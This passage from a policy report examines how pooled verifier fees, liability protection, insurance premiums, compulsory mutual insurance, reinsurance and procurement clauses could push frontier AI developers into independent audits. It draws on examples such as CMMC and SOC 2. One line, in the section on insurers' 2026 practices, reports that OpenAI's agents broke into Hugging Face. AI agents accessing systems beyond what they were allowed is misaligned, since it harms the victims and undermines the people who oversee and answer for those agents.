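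With **pooled fees**, developers pay into a common fund, which pays each verifier a fixed fee. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a policy framework in which Anthropic suggests pooled or government funding so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. Pooling does little by itself if developers still choose their own verifiers, because a verifier known to be lenient will get more work.

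A public body can inspect verifiers by repeating a sample of each one's work. Weil objects that this requires expertise the public body lacks, which was the reason for using private verifiers. That's a fair criticism, but checking a sample takes far fewer experts than doing every audit. In the earlier estimate, ten audits took 50 person-years, so repeating a tenth of the work would take about five.

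**Loss of approval.** Connecticut can remove a verifier if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent, and the harm reveals a material flaw in the verifier's methods. But major accidents are rare. A verifier that has certified five models, each with a 0.7% chance of an accident per year, can expect one accident about every 29 years, so a lenient verifier could earn fees for a long time before anything went wrong. The department can also act against an ineffective or misleading process before any harm occurs, but discovering such a process again requires inspections.

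The best evidence for these remedies comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and three other economists published in 2013, some factories instead got auditors who were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central pool, and knew that others might recheck their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. A judgement about whether a model might help someone build a weapon is also much harder to recheck than a measurement of chimney smoke.

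Assigning verifiers to developers, combined with pooled fees and inspections, therefore looks much better than banning payment that depends on the audit's result, which is the main financial safeguard in California's law. Developers would lose some control over who sees their secrets, so the state should let them object to a particular verifier for a stated reason, such as its work for a competitor.

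### Which developers would accept the offer

Legal protection is worth most to a developer with large assets and many customers in places where claimants can sue. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI fit that description. They are also among the easiest developers to get audited by other means.

Legal protection is worth much less to a small developer. A company with $20 million in assets can lose at most $20 million, however much damage its model does. With the same 1% chance of an accident and 20% chance that claimants win, its expected payment is $40,000. Even full immunity would offset only a small part of the cheapest AAL-1 audit, which costs about $300,000. Immunity might also save legal fees, which can be high even when the developer wins. A laboratory that sells nothing has few customers who might sue it, but outsiders could still sue if one of its internal models escaped and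 did damage.

A developer based abroad may have almost no interest in the offer. To win damages from it, a claimant needs a court with power over the company and a way to collect the money. If the company has no office or assets in the country where the harm occurs, the claimant may have to ask a court in the developer's own country to enforce the judgment, which that court may refuse to do. If that reduces the chance of collecting to one in 50, the $4 million expected payment in the example falls to $80,000, while the audit still costs $3.5 million. Immunity from American lawsuits matters more to a Chinese developer with American subsidiaries or large American contracts than to one that only publishes its weights online, because such lawsuits barely threaten the second developer.

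## Using insurance to reward or require audits

Legal protection reduces what a developer owes to people its models harm. With insurance, the developer owes the same amount, but an insurer pays it in return for a yearly premium. Because the insurer's own money is at stake, it has a good reason to find out how careful the developer is. It can set its terms without waiting for a legislature and change them whenever a policy comes up for renewal. So far, though, insurers have mostly responded to AI by excluding it from their policies.

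### How an insurer can cause an audit

An insurer can make use of an audit at four points:

1. Before selling a policy, it asks for an audit and can turn away a developer that refuses.
2. It reads the auditor's report and sets the premium, charging less for a good result.
3. While the policy runs, it checks that the developer has kept up its standards, for example by requiring new tests every quarter.
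4. After an accident, it can refuse to pay if the developer misled the auditor or broke a condition of the policy.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process for companies that build or use AI agents. It suggests two rounds of auditing, with time in between to fix problems. A company that fixes nothing would pay more or lose its cover at renewal. The lead author works for AIUC, which sells such insurance, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers.

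The fourth step already happens in cyber insurance, where disputes arise over customers that misdescribed their security certificate or let it lapse. The risk that the insurer will refuse to pay gives a developer a strong reason to keep following the practices the auditor saw. But if the insurer refuses and the developer is bankrupt, the victims get nothing. A better contract would require the insurer to pay the victims first and then let it recover the money from the developer.

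Refusing to cover unaudited developers gives them a stronger incentive to get audited than charging them higher premiums, provided that their customers insist on insurance. Many customers do, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) calls general liability and cyber policies practically a prerequisite for selling to large businesses. If those policies required an audit, developers would need one to sell to these businesses, even those that had never heard of frontier AI audits. In the earlier inequality, a premium discount raises only I, while making an audit a condition of cover can raise S, the profit on sales that the developer would otherwise lose.

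### The discount at which an audit pays for itself

Trout and colleagues give a formula for pricing AI insurance, which simplifies to:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is how often incidents happen for a given amount of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The adjustments reflect the system's design, the industry it serves and the chance that many customers suffer losses at once.

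Suppose a developer wants $300 million of cover, and the insurer estimates a 1% chance each year of claims that use up the whole amount. The expected loss is $3 million a year. If the insurer makes no adjustments and needs 40% of the premium for running costs, profit and the cost of capital, it charges $5 million. The developer then does well in an AAL-2 audit, and the insurer lowers its estimate to 0.7%. The expected loss falls to $2.1 million and the premium to $3.5 million, a discount of 30%.

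The developer saves $1.5 million, which more than covers the auditor's $1 million fee. But the earlier example put the full cost of the audit at $3.5 million, including staff time, delay, exposure of secrets and the risk of a bad finding. The audit also won a contract worth $1.2 million in profit, so the discount has to supply the remaining $2.3 million. (L drops out here because the insurer now pays the claims, so any fall in them shows up in the premium.)

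| Discount on a $5 million premium | Saving | After the auditor's fee | After all costs and the extra contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.0 million | $0 | −$1.3 million |
| 25% | $1.25 million | $0.25 million | −$1.05 million |
| 30% | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | −$0.8 million |
| 40% | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | −$0.3 million |
| 46% | $2.3 million | $1.3 million | $0 |

Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering reviews. Discounts of that size would cover the auditor's fee in this example but not the other costs.

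The result depends heavily on how much insurance the developer buys. With a 30% discount, the developer would break even at a premium of about $7.7 million, which at the same rate buys $460 million of cover. A start-up with a $25 million policy would save $125,000 on a premium of about $417,000, which is less than half the price of the cheapest AAL-1 audit.

Discounts also appeal mainly to developers that expect to pass. A developer that fears a bad finding can skip the audit and pay the standard premium. But as careful developers move to the discounted rate, the standard rate has to cover a riskier group, so it should rise. Skipping the audit then becomes more expensive each year, unless a rival insurer offers a lower rate without requiring an audit.

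### What insurers are doing in 2026

The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced templates for excluding generative AI from coverage, effective January 2026. More than 60 insurance groups have since filed to adopt AI exclusions, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Fathom, the non-profit behind the model legislation on private verifiers, sponsored the research.

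The insurers that filed to exclude AI from their cover include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and W.R. Berkley. State regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Berkley's wording would remove cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a claimant alleged that AI was used.

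Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it. She has a commercial interest in this claim, but it fits the regulatory filings. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers can also reduce cover through small changes to definitions, which customers may not notice.

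*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most policies still don't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and it leaves both insurers and policyholders unsure what is covered. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it was unclear whether the victim's own cyber policy applied. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* explains that most such policies require the attack to come from an unauthorised human or from malicious code sent by one.

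An exclusion encourages auditing only if an insurer offers to sell the cover back to companies that pass an audit. Otherwise, a carefully audited company loses its cover along with a careless one. A few specialist insurers have started to sell explicit AI cover. The details below come from CSIS, and each limit is the most cover that one customer can buy.

| Seller | What it covers | Limit or condition |
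|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million; the customer must be certified under AIUC's own standard |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false outputs and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
| Munich Re | An AI system that misses an agreed accuracy target | Insurer and customer agree on the target first |
| AXA XL | Tampering with training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |
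| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | For medium-sized and large companies that use it |

AIUC comes closest to making insurance depend on an audit. Its founders include an early employee of Anthropic and METR's former chief operating officer. Its chief executive, who also has a commercial interest in the claim, told Fortune (2025) that insurance for AI agents was about to be big business. To get cover, a customer must meet a standard called AIUC-1, which requires outside tests every quarter. But the standard covers products built on a model and has no controls for the company that supplies the model, so an AIUC-1 certificate is not a frontier AI audit. One of AIUC's few named customers is ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices.

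No frontier developer appears to have disclosed an insurance policy that depends on a frontier AI audit. OpenAI reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, although Semafor noted in October 2025 that the figure was disputed.

Insurance for businesses that use frontier models might eventually put pressure on developers to get audited. For now, though, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by the underlying model, because three providers supply over 80% of the business market and one defect could affect thousands of customers. This exclusion protects insurers, but it also removes their reason to care whether the developer has been audited. An insurer could instead cover such losses up to a low limit, and only for models whose developers have a current audit. Business customers would then have a reason to ask Anthropic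 or OpenAI for one.

### Whether insurance makes companies more careful

A company with insurance has less to lose from an accident, so it may take more risks, which economists call moral hazard. Trout says insurance has a net regulatory effect if the insurer's demands reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of an accident without insurance. Once insured, it cuts its safety budget and the chance rises to 1.2%. If the insurer requires a thorough audit that lowers the chance by 0.3 percentage points, the chance falls to 0.9% and the public is safer than it was without insurance. If the audit is superficial and lowers the chance by only 0.1 points, the chance is 1.1% and the public is less safe than it was without insurance.

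Trout looks at two things to predict which outcome is more likely. One is how badly the company's incentives were distorted before it bought insurance. A company may be careless because it is racing competitors, because it could not pay for a disaster anyway, because rivals would benefit from its safety research, or because its founders are overconfident. Insurance can help more in those cases.

It also matters whether the insurer is likely to make an effort to reduce risk. Trout finds that insurers work harder with large commercial customers than with small ones, and when a single claim could cost the insurer a great deal. Specialist insurers, especially mutuals, which are owned by their customers, are particularly good at limiting moral hazard. Clear and strict liability matters too, because if a good lawyer can defeat most claims, an insurer may find it cheaper to pay for lawyers than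 for safety engineers.

Both outcomes have happened before. After American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the early 1900s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, although better technology contributed too. But studies cited in the 2025 paper found that insurers covering company directors often did little to prevent misconduct, and that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits.

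Trout concludes that insurance for frontier AI could help most with catastrophes that harm third parties, and much less with ordinary product failures, for which customers already punish developers. But Trout does not expect developers and insurers to arrange catastrophe cover unless governments intervene. Trout now works for AIUC but did the research before joining.

Cyber insurance is the closest recent comparison, and the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff think it mostly failed to improve security. According to CSIS's summary of their 2025 study, insurers competed on price, set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They may also have financed criminals by paying ransoms. Trout accepts part of this criticism, noting that insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who kept investigators from telling a company what had gone wrong, because the findings could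 be evidence of negligence.

Trout and colleagues offer some evidence in cyber insurers' favour. The best quarter of the 20 largest American groups paid out, on average, a 29% smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market as a whole. During the ransomware surge, the gap in this share between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. A survey of German businesses found that losses at insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by about 250%.

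These figures show that some insurers are much better than others at choosing or managing customers. They are weaker evidence that insurance makes companies safer. An insurer can improve its results by turning away badly protected companies, which then remain badly protected. The German companies that bought insurance may also have been more careful to begin with.

Cyber insurers used to rely on yearly questionnaires. They now scan customers' systems continuously and largely agree on requiring certain controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. An insurer can check for that control in minutes, but checking whether a frontier developer has really tested its model for dangerous abilities takes months. A busy insurer will therefore be more tempted to accept a superficial answer from the developer.

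### Why frontier developers are hard to insure

Insurers usually set prices based on past claims, but AI has little claims history, and the losses so far vary widely. CSIS lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over a false answer from an airline's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Insurers can partly make up for the lack of data by testing the system, but tests can't show how often a disaster that has never happened will occur.

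Nuclear insurers had to estimate the risk of accidents with almost no history to go on. In the 1970s, they estimated one serious accident every 400 reactor-years, while the latest government report estimated one every 20,000. Trout says the insurers' figure turned out to be roughly right. For $300 million of cover on one reactor, the insurers' estimate implies an expected loss of $750,000 a year, and the government's implies $15,000. An insurer that picks the wrong figure for AI could charge too little to justify paying for an audit, or so much that nobody buys the policy.

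Insurers also know much less about a developer's models than the developer does, and CSIS considers this the most basic obstacle to insuring AI. When a developer restricts a powerful model to trusted users, an underwriter (the person who decides whether to offer cover) may have no way to examine it. An audit would help because the auditor can examine the model, so insurers have a reason to want audits even before they know how to price the results.

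Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay about $10 million in an average year, and more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and one defect would hit them all, the average is still $10 million, but each year there is a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. An audit might make that defect less likely, but the losses would still come all at once, so the insurer would still need enough capital to cover them.

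**Losses beyond any insurer's means** are a harder limit. Trout estimates that even the best-insured companies have no more than about $20 billion of cover. OpenAI's reported $300 million is 1.5% of that. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

A low limit also weakens the insurer's incentive to improve safety. If an accident does $2 billion of damage and the policy limit is $300 million, the insurer pays at most 15% of the loss. An audit that cuts the annual chance of the accident by 0.3 percentage points prevents $6 million of expected harm a year but saves the insurer at most $0.9 million a year on average. The insurer won't pay for an audit that costs more than it saves the insurer.

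The richest developers can do without outside insurers. Google, Microsoft and Meta have used captives, which are insurance companies owned by the business they insure, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them. A captive has no independent reason to demand an audit from its owner, though an outside company that takes on part of the captive's risk might. Anthropic could afford its copyright settlement even though its insurance did not fully cover it. A 30% discount on a $5 million premium gives developers of that size little incentive to get audited.

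### Making insurance compulsory

A government could require developers to buy cover from an outside insurer instead of insuring themselves. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modelled on the insurance required for nuclear power.

The American nuclear scheme dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. As Trout and colleagues describe it, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for anything beyond that. Insurers inspect the plants and charge more to insure those with worse safety reviews. A mutual insurer called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited covers some of the industry's other risks.

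Trout proposes an insurance requirement for frontier AI that would apply only to a few major developers, cover catastrophes instead of everyday claims, and not let a developer satisfy it with its own captive insurer. Trout would prefer the developers to form a mutual insurer. If they did not, the government could make insurers offer cover through a joint pool. A broader requirement for small policies would probably do less to promote audits, since an insurer with little at stake per customer will not pay to examine each one closely.

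A mutual would give developers a direct financial interest in having one another audited. Suppose six developers share the cost of a $12 billion catastrophe equally. If an audit of one developer lowers the annual chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, each of the other five saves $2 million a year on average. Together they save $10 million, nearly three times the full cost of the audit in the earlier example. Competitors should not read each other's secrets, so the mutual would need its own staff or outside auditors to do the audits.

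The members could also agree to be lenient with one another. Regular premiums would make that less likely, because members would pay for bad practices before an accident. The nuclear industry had a form of shared liability from 1975, but it owed the money only after an accident. According to Trout, nuclear operators set up an effective body to police themselves only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

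CSIS points out that the nuclear comparison has limits. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors in known places under one regulator, and an accident happens at one site. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies in different industries. This is a serious problem for deciding which losses count as one catastrophe, but less of a problem for deciding who must buy insurance, because there are even fewer leading AI developers than reactors.

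Critics can also object that a mandate gives insurers too much power. If a developer cannot operate without cover and no insurer will sell it any, insurers have effectively banned it without any public decision. A joint pool that must offer cover avoids this, but someone still has to set the price. Insurers also do not have to weigh a model's public benefits, so a legislature would need to decide what the policy covers, set a minimum standard for the audit, and give developers a way to appeal.

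Others doubt that governments need to intervene. Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated and that a market will develop as it did for cyber risks. They may be right about everyday claims, since several insurers have begun selling AI cover without government help. But the policies on sale cover at most about $50 million, and cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature. A market for small claims would also do little about catastrophes, which are the main reason for wanting frontier AI audits.

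Government help with the largest losses could weaken the incentive for audits if it is too generous. CSIS favours preparing a federal backstop, but only for losses beyond what insurers and developers pay. The government could also require every developer that benefits from the backstop to have a current audit.

Unlike voluntary insurance, mandatory insurance could reach a laboratory that sells nothing, as long as the law required coverage before training or using a very powerful model, not just before selling it.

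### Carrying one audit condition across borders

Insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers, which take over part of an insurer's risk in return for part of the premium. The largest reinsurers operate worldwide. Trout and colleagues recommend that reinsurers encourage or require insurers to recognise good AI standards.

Suppose a local insurer wants to sell a developer $100 million of cover but can afford to keep only $10 million of the risk. A reinsurer agrees to take the other $90 million if the developer has an AAL-2 audit that meets a named standard. The local insurer must then require the audit or decline most of the cover. If the reinsurer uses the same clause in South Korea, France and Brazil, developers in all three countries face the same audit requirement without any new law or treaty.

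Insurance requirements have had international effects before. In 2012, the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for ships carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all the world's major oil ports required the insurance, so most tankers could not deliver the oil and stopped loading it. Iran's exports fell sharply, according to CSIS.

Those sanctions worked because ports turned away ships without cover. AI models can reach users without a similar check, since anyone can download open weights and a business can sign up online without seeing the developer's insurance policy. A reinsurer's condition is therefore most effective where someone checks for insurance, such as a large corporate buyer or a public body whose contracts require AI cover.

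Many countries let only locally licensed insurers sell policies, but this is a smaller obstacle than it seems because a local insurer can issue the policy and pass most of the risk to a foreign reinsurer. The reinsurer can require an audit as a condition of taking on that risk, but this fails when the local insurer does not need foreign money. Some countries also make insurers offer business to domestic reinsurers first.

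Chinese insurers may soon have little need for foreign reinsurers. In March 2026, four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines calling for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance in priority technologies, including AI. The state-controlled insurer PICC already covers some claims over AI-generated content. If Chinese insurers can rely on state reserves, foreign reinsurers will not be able to require audits by threatening to withdraw their cover. The Chinese government could, however, help spread audits by making them a condition of support from the reserves.

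Reinsurers cannot offer a developer cover in return for an audit if sanctions forbid them to deal with it. The developer may then turn to an insurer in its own country or go without cover. A government that wants audits more than it wants to isolate the company could exempt insurance and auditing from the sanctions, though the auditor might still need permission to exchange technical information.

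The biggest obstacle in many places is weak liability law. A developer that victims can't successfully sue has little reason to insure against lawsuits. The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, and British claimants must usually prove negligence against an unsettled standard of care, according to CSIS. In the earlier example of a developer based abroad, the difficulty of collecting damages cut the expected payment to $80,000 a year. If that developer insured the whole amount with the same 40% margin, its premium would be about $133,000, so even waiving the entire premium would not cover the cost of an AAL-1 audit.

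Competition between reinsurers also weakens this approach. If one insists on an audit and another does not, the developer's insurer can go to the second. The leading reinsurers could agree to require audits, but an agreement to refuse customers might break competition law. It would be safer for each to decide separately whether to require an independent public standard.

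## Making an audit a condition of sale or investment

A customer can refuse to buy from an unaudited developer without pricing the developer's risk, which an insurer must do before an audit can change the premium. In the earlier worked example, an AAL-2 audit cost the developer $3.5 million, and lower insurance premiums and legal protection recovered $0.5 million. At a 30% profit margin, the developer would need about $10 million of sales that depend on the audit to recover the remaining $3 million.

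Some public buyers spend far more than that. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. At the same margin, one such contract could earn a developer $60 million, about 17 times the cost of the audit. But in August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products to federal agencies for $1. Losing a contract at that price would cost a developer almost nothing in the short run, although the developer presumably hopes it will lead to more business later.

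### Writing the audit into a contract

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write frontier AI auditing into their purchasing rules, with particularly strong requirements for uses such as health and defence. A supplier could satisfy a clause that asks only for "an independent audit" with a two-year-old report on a different model. The wording below is more specific, and its numbers are starting points for negotiation.

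1. The Supplier shall give the Buyer an independent auditor's report on the Model and its Developer before the contract begins, and a new report every 12 months. The auditor must have finished collecting evidence no more than six months before the Buyer receives the report.
2. The report shall cover the Model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and how the Developer protects the Model's weights and decides whether to release it.
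3. The audit shall meet at least AAL-1. If the Buyer will use the Model in defence, health care or critical infrastructure, the audit shall meet AAL-2 and also cover any more capable model that the Developer uses internally.
4. The auditor shall appear on the list in Annex A. It shall have no financial interest in the Developer and shall not have designed anything it examines.
5. The Supplier shall tell the Buyer within five working days if the Developer replaces the Model, weakens a safeguard or has a serious security incident. Within 30 days, the auditor shall state which of its conclusions still hold.
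6. If a report is late or describes a serious problem that the Developer has not fixed, the Buyer may withhold 10% of each payment. After 90 days, it may end the contract without compensation. If the problem puts people in immediate danger, it may stop using the Model at once.

The clause names the Developer separately because governments often buy AI through a reseller or a cloud company. If it put every duty on the supplier, an auditor could end up examining a reseller that has never seen the model's training records. A reseller also can't give an auditor access to a developer's offices, so it would have to get the developer to agree to this before bidding. Partnership on AI thinks that demand from buyers may help assurers get access to AI systems, but that governments may also have to act more directly.

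The fifth item matters more than the age limit in the first. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. With only an age limit, a developer that updates its model every two months could supply a five-month-old report that meets the contract but describes a model nobody uses any more.

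The penalties increase in stages because a buyer that relies on a model every day will hesitate to end the contract. On a $4 million contract, the buyer could withhold up to $400,000 without interrupting its own work. A buyer could also require the developer to carry insurance for AI-related losses, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

### What governments ask for now

None of the governments in the table below appears to require a frontier AI audit before buying a model. Where they require an independent check, it concerns cybersecurity.

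| Buyer | Current or proposed practice | Independent audit, self-declaration or neither |
|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies | A proposed contract clause on AI and government data | Self-declaration |
| US agencies buying cloud services | FedRAMP, a security authorisation scheme | Usually an independent assessment of the cloud service's security |
| US defence | CMMC, a cybersecurity certification | Self-declaration, with some government checks; independent assessment suspended |
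| California | Proposed certifications for AI vendors | Self-declaration |
| UK | Questions to bidders about their use of AI; a basic cybersecurity certificate for many contracts | Mostly self-declaration |
| EU | Voluntary model clauses for buying AI | Neither by default, but the buyer can reserve a right to audit |
| Singapore | AI Verify, a voluntary testing toolkit | Neither |

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts shared by many American agencies, published a draft AI clause in March 2026. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) lists six main obligations, starting with a duty to disclose which AI systems the contractor uses. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) says the clause would also cover how vendors manage changes and would override their own commercial terms. Overriding those terms is important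 for audits because a developer's standard terms might otherwise forbid the access an auditor needs.

GSA proposed a revised version in June. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes it as covering data protection, intellectual property and ethical development when contractors process government data with large language models. Neither version appears to require an independent audit. But if GSA adds an audit requirement to a clause it already inserts in AI contracts, the requirement could reach many agencies at once.

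California's Governor Newsom signed an executive order on 30 March 2026 that gave two state departments until 28 July to recommend new certifications for AI vendors. Vendors would "attest to and explain" their safeguards, according to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026), so they would vouch for themselves. Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes that the order applies to vendors from anywhere in the country, but lacks the force of law and does not tell agencies to reopen existing contracts. Once California has approved independent verification organisations under SB 813, it could ask vendors for a report from one of them instead of a signed statement.

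British buyers can ask bidders to disclose their use of AI. Many contracts that involve personal data also require Cyber Essentials, a certificate that at its basic level relies on a questionnaire the company fills in itself. The EU's model clauses let a public body inspect a supplier's compliance or send an auditor to do it, but buyers can leave the clauses out. In Singapore, companies can use AI Verify to test their own systems against a set of principles and share the results with customers. A right to audit is useful only if the buyer has the money and staff to exercise it, and town councils rarely have either.

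### The Pentagon's cybersecurity certificate

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the closest precedent for making an independent audit a condition of government contracts. The Pentagon wanted to know whether its suppliers actually protected sensitive but unclassified information. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, gives most of the early history.

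| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Contractors that handle this information must meet 110 security requirements |
| 2019 | The Pentagon's inspector general finds that contractors do not meet them consistently |
| 2020 | The Pentagon creates CMMC to check compliance |
| November 2021 | It simplifies the scheme after complaints about cost and complexity |
| October 2024 | It finalises the rule that establishes the new version |
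| 10 November 2025 | The first phase begins, based mainly on self-assessment |
| 13 July 2026 | The Pentagon suspends the second phase, due to start on 10 November |

The scheme's second phase would have made independent assessments a condition of many new contracts. The Pentagon withdrew that requirement in a day, about six years after creating the scheme. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) reports that officials must also remove independent assessments from tenders and contracts that already required them.

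The Pentagon blamed cost and a shortage of assessors. The US Small Business Administration put the total cost of compliance at up to $593,800 for a small firm that needs an independent assessment, and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself (SBA, 2026). If the two kinds of firm are otherwise similar, about two-thirds of the higher figure comes from meeting the security requirements, which still apply. The Pentagon's estimates for the assessments alone ranged from $4,042 to $117,768. A buyer that drops an audit to save suppliers money may therefore save them less than it expects.

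Sources also disagree about whether there are too few assessors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, quotes the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, on the ratio of more than 100,000 companies to roughly 100 assessment firms: "the math just simply doesn't math". But ISI Defense's *CMMC Bottleneck* estimates that assessors had capacity for 1,496 assessments in one month and used 8% of it. ISI, which sells help with compliance, says the rest went unused because contractors were not ready.

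Both accounts can be right. Assessors sat idle because contractors had little reason to pay early. But if 120,000 firms needed a new certificate every three years, assessors would have to complete about 3,300 assessments a month, more than double ISI's capacity figure. That is probably too pessimistic, because SBA's count of 120,000 seems to include some firms that could have assessed themselves. Also, the requirement could start appearing in new contracts in November, but existing contracts would have continued without it.

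By August 2026, about 2,000 contractors had a certificate from an independent assessor, according to The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits the assessment firms. That is under 2% of the SBA's figure. The number of certified individual assessors had grown from 633 in December to more than 1,100. More people were becoming assessors because of the deadline when the Pentagon removed it, which taught them that the government might not keep its commitments.

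GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors and that frequent waivers could undermine the scheme. Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026) reports an inspector general's finding that the Pentagon did not effectively confirm that assessment firms met every requirement before authorising them.

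For now, the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and a few checks by its own staff. The case of one contractor, LOGZONE, shows the weakness of that approach. Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026) reports that government assessors gave LOGZONE −170 on a scale from −203 to 110, and that in June 2026 the company paid $507,144 to settle allegations that it had knowingly made false claims about two Navy contracts. The Cyber AB argues that self-assessment has failed, though it has an interest in saying so because it accredits assessors. It also admits that its own self-assessments lacked rigour, which it attributes to security staff being reluctant to tell their bosses about what looks like their own poor performance. Staff at an AI developer could face the same pressure.

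More than half of the over 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's review supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). By late October, the task force running the review had outlined short- and medium-term steps for the programme, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported. The Department of War's official *About CMMC* page still describes the programme as paused.

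A defence law signed in December 2025 told the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI companies it buys from, and suggested building on existing schemes such as CMMC. These requirements would be far easier to manage than CMMC because they would cover perhaps a dozen developers instead of 100,000 contractors, and most of those developers could pay $1 million for an audit. Specialists would still be in short supply, so a buyer should announce the requirement early and start with its largest contracts. It should also decide in advance what to accept if no auditor is available, such as a shorter review by government testers. Otherwise, it will have to either waive the requirement or lose the supplier.

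### Private buyers and the SOC 2 report

Some large defence companies acted without waiting for the government. In April 2026, L3Harris's missile business asked suppliers that handle sensitive information to prove by 30 July that they were certified wherever its Pentagon contracts required it. Lockheed Martin took a gentler approach, letting suppliers skip a cybersecurity risk survey if they have completed an assessment at the middle level of CMMC, whether through an independent assessor or a self-assessment. Secureframe, which sells compliance software, points out that the Pentagon's July memo contains no instruction for companies to drop demands they made for their own reasons.

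Software buyers have made SOC 2 reports routine, though no law requires them. These reports describe how a company protects its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, and an independent, licensed accounting firm examines the company and gives an opinion. A Type I report covers whether the controls are well designed on a particular date, while a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period, typically three months to a year.

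These reports spread largely because they save work. Suppose a software company has 200 business customers, and each sends a security questionnaire that takes 15 hours to answer. At $100 an hour, answering them all costs $300,000. A $50,000 report that replaces most of the questionnaires saves the company money even if its security does not improve. Once many sellers have a report, buyers' purchasing departments add it to their standard checklists, and a start-up may be unable to sell to large companies without one.

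When buyers check only that a report exists, sellers have no reason to pay for a thorough one. The seller chooses the auditor and decides which systems to include. The report must cover security, but the seller can leave out other topics, such as privacy. Software companies now collect much of the evidence automatically and introduce customers to accounting firms, which has made reports quicker and cheaper. Automation can improve an audit by checking every computer instead of a sample, but practitioners often complain of near-identical reports from firms that did little testing.

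Sellers normally share SOC reports only under a confidentiality agreement, so it is hard to measure how common weak ones are. The AICPA imposes some discipline by having other accountants review the work of firms that issue the reports. SOC 2's predecessor, SAS 70, concerned controls relevant to financial accounts, but technology companies advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified" as if that proved they were secure.

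Frontier AI audits could follow the same path if buyers accept any document with "audit" in the title. The Cyber AB suggests that the Pentagon could recognise Type II reports "with appropriate scoping", and the scoping condition is the important part. A buyer should read at least the list of what the auditor examined and the exceptions it found. Buyers could also share the work of reading audits. For example, 20 companies could each pay $10,000 a year to a group that reads every frontier audit closely and tells members which are superficial. Auditors would then have something to lose by issuing a weak audit.

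### Cloud marketplaces and investors

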